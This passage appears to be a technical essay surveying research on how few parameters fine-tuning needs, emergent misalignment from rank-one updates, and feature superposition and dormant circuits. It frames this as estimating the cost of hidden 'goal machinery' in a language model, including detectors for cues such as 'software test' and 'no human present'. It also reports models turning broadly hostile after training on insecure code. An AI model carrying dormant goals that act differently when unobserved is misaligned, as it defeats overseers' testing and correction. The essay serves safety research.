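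The training method mattered too. When the same model learned by predicting the text of correct solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 adjustable numbers and 84% with 120, and this method worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues argue that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, nearly all of it relevant, whereas imitation also makes the model store incidental details of the wording. Pretraining is imitation of this kind, so we can infer little from the figure of 13 about how many numbers a model would need to learn something during pretraining.

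### Guessing the weights

If a useful change takes so little information, a random change might sometimes find it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model. They define the solution density as the chance that the noise ε improves a score s by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with size. On some tasks, most random changes helped.

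Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method. They make thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, keep the 50 that do best on a set of training problems, and choose each answer by a vote among them. With 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this method solved 86.7% of the GSM8K test problems. Of those 86.7 points, 19.0 came from problems where the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had answered incorrectly. Specifying one of the 3,000 copies takes less than 12 bits, though a single copy does much worse than the vote.

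The method achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining and little on very small ones. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts curves. Random changes to its weights barely altered the output before training. After the network had trained on several kinds of curve, they produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. Pretraining seems to bring the weights close to many other settings that produce variations on what the network has learned. Gan and Isola leave open how far random guessing can go beyond the base model's abilities, and their gains levelled off as they made more guesses.

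The changes that most improved one task also tended to make others worse, and this specialisation increased with model size. The average loss over all text may be nearly flat in many directions because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

### Why the number varies

The same network can need very different numbers of trained parameters for the same problems, depending on the style of solution it is trained on. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K with 14 styles of solution. For each style, they looked for the smallest low-rank update that reached a common accuracy threshold on the training problems.

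| What the model learned to write | Trained parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy on GSM8K test problems |
|---|---|---|
| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.49 | 62.8% |
| Unrestricted reasoning, then the answer | 2.05 | 67.5% |
| One or two sentences of explanation, then the answer | 3.92 | 59.0% |
| Brief equations, then the answer | 533 | 44.6% |
| The answer alone | 5,246 | 14.9% |

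The last figure exceeds the model's parameter count because a full-rank update trains two matrices for every one it modifies. Across all 14 styles, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy on the GSM8K test and five harder variants (rank correlation 0.93). Length alone did not explain the results. Adding four irrelevant steps to the short explanations raised the requirement from 3.92 million trainable parameters to 2.7 billion.

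A plausible explanation is that written steps divide a problem into pieces the model can already handle. To answer at once, the model has to do the whole calculation internally, which it has apparently not learned to do.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, try to calculate in advance how many adjustable numbers are needed. A random d-dimensional slice of parameter space usually misses the low-loss region when d is small and usually meets it once d passes a fairly sharp threshold. Earlier theory predicted this threshold from the curvature of the loss and the distance to a solution. Cheng and colleagues also take into account the direction to the solution.

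The direction of the solution from the starting point matters. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the solution is one unit away. By the formula ½hδ² from the section on pruning, the starting point has an excess loss of 5 if the solution lies along the steep direction and 0.05 if it lies along the shallow one. If an excess of 0.1 is acceptable, the second case needs no training. In experiments with simple quadratic losses and with curvatures from neural networks, the new formula closely tracked the measured thresholds. On full image and language models, the transitions were also sharp but depended on the training procedure. The theory assumes that curvature stays constant between the start and the solution, which is more plausible for a small adjustment than for a new ability.

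A parameter count also doesn't show how much information each parameter holds. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed low-rank updates after training and measured the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss on unseen examples. For worked maths solutions, the update to Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per number. Their standard update for this model has about 40 million numbers, so the file is roughly two megabytes, compared with 26 bytes for the 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues. The two results are compatible because reproducing the text of solutions is much more demanding than getting the answers right.

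Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version already specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03 bits per number for the same data, so prior knowledge of a subject doesn't always make an update more compressible. David and colleagues also found that updates needed more bits as the amount of distinct training material grew, as expected if part of an update stores new content.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions paired with the working for a different problem, keeping only the final answer correct. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they heavily compressed the update, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than the original model's. Mismatched working can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so the compressed update must mostly have helped it use what it already knew.

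### Broad misalignment from a rank-one update

Small updates can also change a model's apparent values. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad output, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using updates of different ranks. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. If the rank-one update covered every weight matrix in the layers, as in their other runs, it had about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, or 0.03% of the model.

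| Rank of update | Answers both coherent and misaligned | Coherent answers | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced only about 0.3% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to a "persona" direction that exists in the model's activations before any of this training. A small update lowers the loss by strengthening that direction, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A larger update can learn the coding habit separately. As evidence, adding the direction to another version of the model that shared only its pretraining raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

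The relationship between rank and misalignment varies between models and experiments. The 7B and 14B versions showed no peak at rank one, and full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made the 32B model misaligned in 22% of its answers. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that changing a single layer was enough to cause misalignment, and that the effect was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4.

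In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with the smallest update, a single rank-one change to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For one matrix in this model's layers, such a change has at most about 19,000 numbers. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, though its responses to openly harmful requests hardly changed. Training on 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to correct the model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. That resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the good and bad answers equally long. They conclude that the effect is fragile and depends on superficial properties of the data.

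The experiments show that a very small change can shift which existing pattern of behaviour a model follows. A harmful persona is not a mechanism for pursuing goals, since no test required the model to choose outputs for their effects.

### Redirecting an ability and building one

An update can redirect an ability by changing when or how strongly the network uses a computation it already has, or build one by adding a computation the network could not do before. Most real updates do some of both, but the small counts of adjustable numbers come almost entirely from redirection.

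There is less evidence on building new abilities, and the numbers are usually larger. Memorising random labels took almost four trained numbers per image, and answering maths problems without written steps took billions. Learning to recognise digits or play Pong from random weights took far fewer. But the 750 numbers trained for the digit network set the values of all 199,210 of its weights, so they measure how many values training had to choose, not how many parameters the finished ability uses. Similarly, training 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics only because billions of others already support it.

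The goal itself is therefore the easiest part of goal machinery to add, since a small update could supply a pointer to a concept the predictor already has. Influencing the output is similarly easy where the network already has a direction that changes the relevant behaviour, as the persona experiments suggest.

Planning might need few adjustable numbers or many. An update might only have to redirect any planning the network already does to predict people who plan. But current models do much of their best reasoning in writing, and a predictor scored on someone else's text cannot write out its own plan, so it would have to plan internally. If the results from Gemma-3 4B carry over, planning internally could take vastly more capacity than planning in writing, and the update would have to build the machinery for it. The same applies to reasoning about the training process, unless predicting text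 already requires such reasoning.

Most of these experiments also score only the new behaviour, so they provide little evidence about how much ordinary prediction suffers. Researchers who tested other abilities often found losses. David and colleagues report that an update trained on correct maths solutions left Qwen2.5-7B with 44% of its original accuracy on harder mathematics. The training included nothing to protect that accuracy, so the loss may have been avoidable.

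Protecting the model's existing behaviour requires reliably detecting when the new one should apply. A rank-one update changes the output in proportion to a·x, the match between the input and the update's chosen direction. On ordinary text that match is rarely exactly zero, so even an update meant for rare occasions slightly alters predictions on nearly all of it. A detector with a threshold could suppress these small matches, but it would still have to distinguish its trigger from all the other features that share the same activations.

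## Interference between features that share dimensions

When two features are in superposition, activating one slightly changes the value that later layers read for the other, much as a rank-one update disturbs predictions on ordinary text. This error is called interference, and its size depends on the layer's width (its number of dimensions) and on how often each feature is active.

### A small model of overlapping features

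Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied interference in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list f of n feature values, most of them zero. The network multiplies it by a grid of weights W to get a shorter list h, called the hidden vector, which has only m numbers:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each column wᵢ of the grid is the direction that represents feature i. The network then has to reconstruct all n values from h, and it reads each feature along the same direction that it used to store it:

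estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Substituting the first formula into the second splits the dot product in two:

wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If n is larger than m, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some of the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ are not zero.

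Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to minimise squared reconstruction error. Without the ReLU, a network did best by representing the m most important features and dropping the rest. A network with the ReLU did the same when features were often active, but represented more than m features when they were rarely active. In one experiment, five equally important features were each active 5% of the time. The network represented all five in two dimensions, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

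### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why rarity and the ReLU both matter. Two independent features each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
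|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only in the last row, which occurs with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the readout misses p²/[p(1 − p)] = p/(1 − p) of it. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance.

A linear readout can only scale h and add a constant, so it cannot separate the two features' contributions. Because both features contribute equally to the variation in h, the best linear readout for either feature explains half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are.

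The network could instead use the dimension only for the first feature and always output zero for the second. The expected squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for sharing. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it, which is fifty times smaller.

Some combinations of features remain impossible to recover. Three features can share two dimensions at angles of 120°, and the ReLU readout is then exact whenever only one is active. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no readout can tell these two inputs apart.

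### The size of a typical overlap

In a layer with thousands of dimensions, random directions are a simple guide to how much features overlap. Take two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

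average of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = 1/m

With m = 10,000, the mean squared overlap is 0.0001, and a typical overlap is its square root, 0.01.

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, careful arrangement can hardly reduce their mean squared overlap below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound, which implies that n directions of length 1 in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.000099, only 1% below the random value of 0.0001.

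### The noise from a rarely active feature

Suppose that a network gains an extra feature, active with strength 1 on a share p of all tokens. While it is active, it shifts the readout of another feature by about 1/√m. The rest of the time it has no effect, so the average squared noise that it adds is

p × 1/m = p/m

For a feature active on one token in a million, in a layer with 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.000001/10,000 = 10⁻¹⁰.

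The existing noise is far larger than the noise the extra feature adds. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) approximates the squared noise as the number of active features times their average squared strength, divided by m. If 50 features of strength 1 are active at once, the squared noise is 50/10,000 = 0.005. The extra feature increases this by one part in 50 million. Every other feature's readout already has this noise, so the proportional increase is the same in each.

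This calculation is the best argument for the spare-room hypothesis. A rarely active feature adds almost no noise, and one that is never active on training text adds none. When the feature does become active, it causes less disturbance in a wider layer.

The estimate assumes, however, that the extra feature is active only when it should be. Its readout also picks up noise from the 50 common features, with a typical size of √0.005, or 0.07. If a detector responds when the readout exceeds 0.5 and the noise follows a normal distribution, a false alarm requires noise seven standard deviations above average, which happens less than once in a trillion tokens. In a layer with only 1,000 dimensions, the typical noise is 0.22, and the detector would respond wrongly on about 1.3% of tokens. That is roughly 13,000 times as often as its real trigger occurs, and the p in the formula has to include these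 false alarms. Guo and colleagues use the same normal approximation and caution that it overstates how much noise gets past the ReLU, so the true rate may be lower. Even so, a rare feature causes this little interference only in a layer wide enough to detect it reliably.

### How training divides the dimensions

The noise calculation leaves every other feature's direction where it was. Training can also move the directions, and an extra feature might then leave less room for the others. Scherlis and colleagues measure this room with the capacity introduced earlier, the fraction of one dimension that a feature gets:

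Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all j including i

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the 120° triangle has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. A million random directions of equal length in 10,000 dimensions have a capacity of about 0.01 each.

At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal value, λ. If another hundredth of a dimension lowered the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving a hundredth from B to A would lower the total loss, so the division of dimensions would not be optimal.

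Features can therefore compete even though a layer always has room for another direction. Adding a feature slightly reduces each existing feature's share of the layer's dimensions, which is worth λ per dimension, but doesn't have to eliminate any of them.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. Their network has to output a weighted sum of squared features, v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. If features are active often enough, sharing dimensions does not help, and the most important features each get a whole dimension until the dimensions run out. If features are rarer, each additional amount of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before, so spreading capacity over more features works better.

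Their formula shows how much rarity matters in an example with six features and three neurons, where one feature is less important than the other five. If every feature is active half the time, the optimal network drops that feature once its importance falls below 85% of the others'. If every feature is active 1% of the time, the threshold falls to about 2%. An extra function has no importance for the loss, so the optimal network gives it no capacity in either case.

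That result supports the displacement hypothesis, but the capacity formula does not account for how often a feature is active. A neighbour's direction reduces Cᵢ by the same amount whether that neighbour is active on every token or on none. This omission makes no difference in Scherlis and colleagues' model, because all its features have the same variance and every overlap produces noise. A dormant feature, however, can overlap others without producing noise, so the earlier estimate that a share c of capacity costs λc is too high for a dormant feature whose direction can overlap the others. The estimate is more accurate for machinery that needs a cleaner direction, since other features would have to move away from that direction.

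### Width and loss in language models

If interference limits real networks, wider ones should have a lower loss, and the formula 1/m predicts how much lower. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this prediction first in the toy model and then in language models.

They gave the features unequal frequencies, like those of words in real text. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represented the most frequent features well and ignored the others. Reversing the rule, so that it pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, produced strong superposition, in which the network represented all the features with some overlap.

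Under weak superposition, nearly all of the loss came from features the model did not represent, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how many rare features remained and how often they occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With other frequency distributions, the loss did not follow a power law.

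Under strong superposition, most of the loss came from overlaps, and it fell approximately as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. It fell faster when frequency declined very steeply. Liu and colleagues summarise their results with an exponent equal to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), which exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5. They observed this rule in experiments and did not derive it.

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the row of weights the model uses to calculate the token's score at the last layer. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All had strong superposition by this measure, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts that loss falls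 as 1/m. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on the Chinchilla models.

Both figures are slightly below 1. Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. The overlap measurements cover only each model's last matrix and depend on treating tokens as the features. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the model's width or the feature statistics.

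Other mechanisms can also produce a power law, and even the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a theory in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors, which wider networks average out. This also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, though they argue that it applies mainly to overparameterized networks. A more common view is that the power law comes from the data. If skills or facts have power-law frequencies and networks learn the common ones first, the loss will also follow a power law.

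These explanations imply different effects from adding a function. If a network is in the weak regime, each dimension belongs to one feature, and an extra function that took a dimension would displace the least valuable feature learned. In the strong regime, the function could overlap with all the other features and would do little harm while inactive. If the averaging theory is right, the function would replace one of many similar parts, and averaging over the remaining parts would work slightly less well.

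How much the loss rises when a whole dimension is removed depends less on the mechanism. If part of the loss is proportional to 1/m, for whatever reason, reducing m from 10,000 to 9,999 raises that part by one ten-thousandth. An extra feature that displaced an average of 0.01 dimensions would raise it by about one part in a million. If the loss from width is proportional to the noise in the readouts, the noise from a feature active on one token in a million would raise it by one part in 50 million. Competition for capacity could thus raise the loss fifty times as much as the noise would, but the increase would still be tiny. Like the Chinchilla formula, these proportions compare separately trained networks, so they are only a rough guide to a single one.

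### Later tests

Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their fit could not separate the effects of width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It proposes that this happens because most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, but it does not rigorously rule out other causes. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account does not explain why the layers are similar.

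Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the results into one formula. Its terms for model size are

c₁/m + c₂/ℓ

where ℓ is the number of layers and c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ, and for a fixed number, the best shape makes the width term twice the depth term. On this account, interference causes two thirds of the loss due to limited size. The formula fits the Chinchilla models well. Liu and Gore consider the evidence from Pythia less conclusive, since they had to estimate the width and depth terms from only six models. A third family, Farseer, cannot separate the terms at all, because its width and depth always increase in the same proportion.

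In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 152 shapes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and compared wide, shallow models with narrow, deep ones of the same size. For each model, they calculated a number that increases when the model's outputs react strongly to changes in the input and when different inputs affect the outputs in overlapping ways. Among models of equal size with at least 10 million parameters, this number's correlation with the loss was 0.95 or more. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.06.

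The results for the larger models are what one would expect if interference contributes to the loss. But the measure combines the strength of the reactions with their overlap, so a correlation with it cannot separate their effects. A trillion-parameter model also has tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

Guo and colleagues returned to the toy model to find out how wide a network must be to represent every feature. If there are n equally frequent features and E are active on average, the width m must reach E log(n/E), up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, that expression is about 265. In narrower networks, some features are barely represented, even though every feature is equally useful. Wider networks give every feature a direction, and their loss falls as 1/m.

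If some features are more frequent than others, the network must be wider to represent them all, and the rarest features are the last to get a direction. The frequent ones occupy more dimensions and receive less noise. So a function active on one token in a million would be among the last to get a direction, even if it helped prediction.

### Where trained networks may differ

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their results generalise to real networks. One reason is that the noise calculation above treats features as independent, but features in text are strongly correlated.

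In the toy model, networks placed features that often occur together at right angles where they could. With less room, they placed these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where they interfere little with each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of which words occur in real internet text. Related words formed clusters, and weight decay made this arrangement more common. Shi and colleagues explain that the overlap between correlated features can help to reconstruct them, so it is not always noise.

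Because features cluster, 1/m can badly underestimate the overlaps that matter for an extra function. A feature that detects whether a text describes a test of an AI system would probably lie close to features for software, examinations and experiments. If its overlap with one of them were 0.3, the squared overlap would be 0.09, which is 900 times the average for random directions in 10,000 dimensions. Each of those neighbours is active far more often than the detector should be, so most of the risk of false alarms would come from a few related features.

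Liu and colleagues found that frequent features had nearly the smallest possible overlaps, while less frequent ones had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. A rare extra feature would therefore probably have more interference than average. Their prediction of 1/m also depends on how fast feature frequencies decline. They measured this decline for tokens, but the frequencies of more abstract features could decline faster.

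Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large model, so the n, E and p in these formulas are guesses. Researchers estimate feature directions from a network's activations, but Shi and colleagues explain that different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. They also review evidence that some concepts occupy several dimensions or lie along curves. If so, counting each direction as one feature gives the wrong number.

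A trained network could have overlapping features and still have spare dimensions, so overlap does not prove that the network is short of room. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which neurons responded to several features although each feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights had put the features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

The toy model also does no more than store features and read them back, whereas goal machinery would have to compute with them, using weights that other computations share.

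## Circuits that share weights and the cost of dormant ones

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that carries out one function, such as recalling a country's capital. Storing a feature takes only a direction in a layer's activations, but a circuit also needs weights, so computing takes more capacity than storing. Because those weights stay in the network even when the circuit is inactive, it can still interfere with other circuits.

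### Why computing costs more than storing

Activations have to record only what is true of the current input. If 50 of a million features are active, specifying which ones takes about 780 bits. The weights have to specify every function the network can carry out, including those unused on the current input.

Adler and Shavit use this difference to derive their lower bound on parameters by counting. Suppose a network must be able to compute m ANDs and output them in any order its user chooses. There are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and each needs its own parameter settings, since identical settings would give identical outputs. Distinguishing m! settings takes log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. For a million ANDs, that is about 18 million bits. The argument assumes nothing about the network's design, and a longer version allows for some errors.

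Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. It computes m chosen ANDs without error, using on the order of √m log m neurons, and its outputs can feed further layers of the same kind. They conclude that any compression method, including pruning, must eventually remove functions. A particular function may still need far fewer parameters than the bound.

Computing with features takes far more units than dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for a single further layer to read every pairwise AND of its features correctly. For a million features with 50 active at once, the formula gives about 9,300 dimensions, so one layer of 10,000 would be enough. But the layer that reads the ANDs needs a separate unit for each one, and there are about 500 billion pairs.

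### Sharing neurons among ANDs

AND operations can share neurons if few features are active at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which each neuron adds up a random set of inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The neuron outputs 0 if only one of its inputs is active and 1 if two are.

A neuron connected to features A, B and C responds when A and B are both active, but also when A and C are. To compute "A and B", the network averages all the neurons connected to both A and B. If A and C are active and B is not, only the few of these neurons that are also connected to C respond, so the average stays close to zero.

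For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, where m is the total number of features, but the power is large. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion. Ignoring constants, that is only 20 times fewer neurons than giving each pair of features its own neuron.

In deep networks, each layer's errors also become part of the next layer's input. To correct these errors, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push each feature back towards 0 or 1. A network D neurons wide can then imitate a logical circuit about D^1.5 wide (ignoring logarithmic factors) on nearly all inputs. For D = 10,000, that is about a million features per layer.

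They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, with an error of roughly 1/√D. Being able to read a function from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. This also suggests that goal machinery might need few new weights to test when to act, because a combination such as "software test" and "no human present" could already be readable. The error in reading it would still cause false alarms.

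### Packing whole circuits into one network

A more general construction goes beyond ANDs by packing many small neural networks into a large one. Each small network can compute anything that a network of its size can. The first version, from 2024, had a mistake in its calculation of how errors build up over several layers. A 2025 version corrects the mistake by arranging the circuits differently.

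Suppose there are T circuits, each with d neurons in every layer, and a large network with D neurons in every layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits cannot all have their own neurons. The construction works as follows:

1. Divide each layer of the large network into d groups of D/d neurons, one group for each neuron of a circuit.
2. Copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons in its group, so that two circuits never share more than one neuron in a group.
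3. Read a circuit neuron's value by averaging its S copies.
4. Change the arrangement from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep sharing neurons.

The weights of one layer of the large network are then a sum over all the circuits:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

For each circuit t, Uₜ reads the circuit's values from the previous layer, wₜ applies the circuit's own weights, and Eₜ writes the results onto its neurons.

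The construction assumes that at most z circuits are active on any input, where z is much smaller than D/d. It also assumes that all the neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero and that small amounts of noise don't change this. Finally, it assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, so their errors tend to cancel instead of adding up in one direction.

The overlap between two circuits follows from the arrangement. Each circuit neuron has S copies among the D/d neurons of its group, so two circuits share a neuron in that group with a probability of about S²d/D. When they do, the average over S copies picks up 1/S of the other circuit's value. The mean squared leak is therefore

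(1/S²) × (S²d/D) = d/D

Making more copies leaves this average unchanged but reduces the worst cases.

### Three sources of error

The overlap error comes directly from the active circuits. If each has a signal of size 1, together they cause a mean squared error of about zd/D in an inactive circuit. Features interfere with each other in the same way when their directions overlap.

The propagation error starts in the second layer and soon becomes the largest source of error. By that layer, each inactive circuit has picked up some noise from the active ones. Its weights are still part of W, so the next layer applies them to this noise and passes the result to the circuit's neurons. Most of these neurons stay at zero because the noise is too weak to switch them on. But the inactive circuit shares some neurons with active circuits, which keep them switched on, and the noise gets through those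 shared neurons.

An active circuit picks up a fraction d/D of the squared noise from each inactive circuit, which itself has squared noise of zd/D. Adding this up over T circuits gives

mean squared error ≈ T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

The typical error is the square root, √(zTd²/D²). Each further layer adds about the same mean squared error again.

The activation error occurs when noise switches a neuron on or off at the wrong time. It adds nothing to the total, because the calculation of the other two errors already assumes that every neuron used by an active circuit lets all the noise through.

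Without the ReLU to block most of the noise, errors would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) in every layer. The purpose of sharing neurons is to make Td larger than D, which puts this factor above 1, so the errors would soon overwhelm the signal.

Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input is harder than keeping the average small, and it adds a factor of z and a logarithm. The largest number of circuits that fit is then, apart from logarithmic factors,

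T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the number of circuits grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument, which applies to any construction.

The number of features a network can store grows much faster with width than the number of circuits it can hold. With 50 features active in 10,000 dimensions, a comparable noise calculation allows on the order of e^25 (70 billion) stored features. The formula for circuits allows about 40,000, even if each circuit is only one neuron wide. Doubling the width squares the number of features but only quadruples the number of circuits.

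### What a dormant circuit costs

The propagation error depends on T, the total number of circuits, although only z of them are active. A dormant circuit's activations are zero, but its weights remain in W and keep turning leaked signals into noise. Even a circuit that never activates during training therefore adds noise on ordinary text, whereas a feature that was never active added none in the noise calculation for single features.

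Take a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and 1,000 circuits of width 100, two of them active at once. The mean squared error in the second layer is

2 × 1,000 × 100²/10,000² = 0.2

The typical error is √0.2, or about 0.45, compared with a signal of 1. Adding one dormant circuit of the same size multiplies the error by √(1,001/1,000), an increase of 0.05%. Running three circuits at once instead of two would raise it by 22%.

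One more dormant circuit therefore takes up very little capacity, but this network is already so crowded that the accumulated error would be as large as the signal by the sixth layer. Together, the circuits have only 10 million weights per layer, a tenth of the weights in each layer of the network. A network can thus have far more weights than its circuits need and still have little room for more independent circuits.

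The error a circuit adds rises steeply with its width. If all the circuits were 1,000 neurons wide instead of 100, ten of them would produce the same error of 0.45, and an eleventh would raise it by 5%.

The formula assumes equal widths, so it doesn't cover adding a single wide circuit to the 1,000 narrow ones. Repeating the calculation for unequal widths shows that a dormant circuit's noise is proportional to the sum of its squared weights. A circuit ten times as wide has a hundred times as many weights. If each is as large as in a narrow circuit, the error in the narrow circuits rises by about 5%. But wider networks usually have smaller weights, so that adding up more inputs doesn't produce larger outputs. With weights scaled down this way, the error rises by about 0.5%.

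The amount of noise that goal machinery adds to other circuits depends on how many weights it adds. It would add few if it reused a planning circuit that the predictor already has. A separate planner would add all of its own weights, which would cause noise on every input that activates other circuits.

These figures assume that circuits are placed without regard to what they do. Training might arrange a dormant circuit so that it picks up less noise, or shrink its weights, but that is a separate question from capacity. The errors are also measured inside the circuits, so they don't translate directly into nats of log loss.

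### A test with hand-set weights

Researchers tested the construction by setting a network's weights by hand instead of training them. Each circuit received a point on a circle and rotated it by a fixed angle in every layer while its on-off switch was on. Every circuit needed this switch to stay silent when inactive, because a rotation alone would have passed on any noise it received. The switch used two of each circuit's four neurons.

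The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 of these circuits, with six copies of each circuit neuron. Without sharing, 250 circuits would have fitted. A circuit counted as working if it located the point better than guessing the average position would.

| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which the average circuit worked | Rotations for which every circuit worked |
|---|---|---|
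| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The formulas predicted the errors well as long as the errors stayed small. Beyond a certain point, noise switched on neurons that should have been off, which let through more noise and switched on still more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". In a crowded network, an extra circuit that pushes the noise past that point could therefore do much more damage than the 0.05% in the example.

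The test also contradicted one of the assumptions. All the circuits had the same kind of switch, so their weights were correlated, and the researchers had to change the construction to stop the errors from adding up. They expect that extra layers for correcting errors would keep the circuits working for longer, but they doubt that many more independent circuits could fit.

According to one of the researchers, the construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, this limit allows 250 circuits, the same number that fit without sharing. In a network of width 10,000, it allows 25,000, compared with 2,500 without sharing. Sharing therefore fits more circuits only when the network is more than about 250 times as wide as each circuit.

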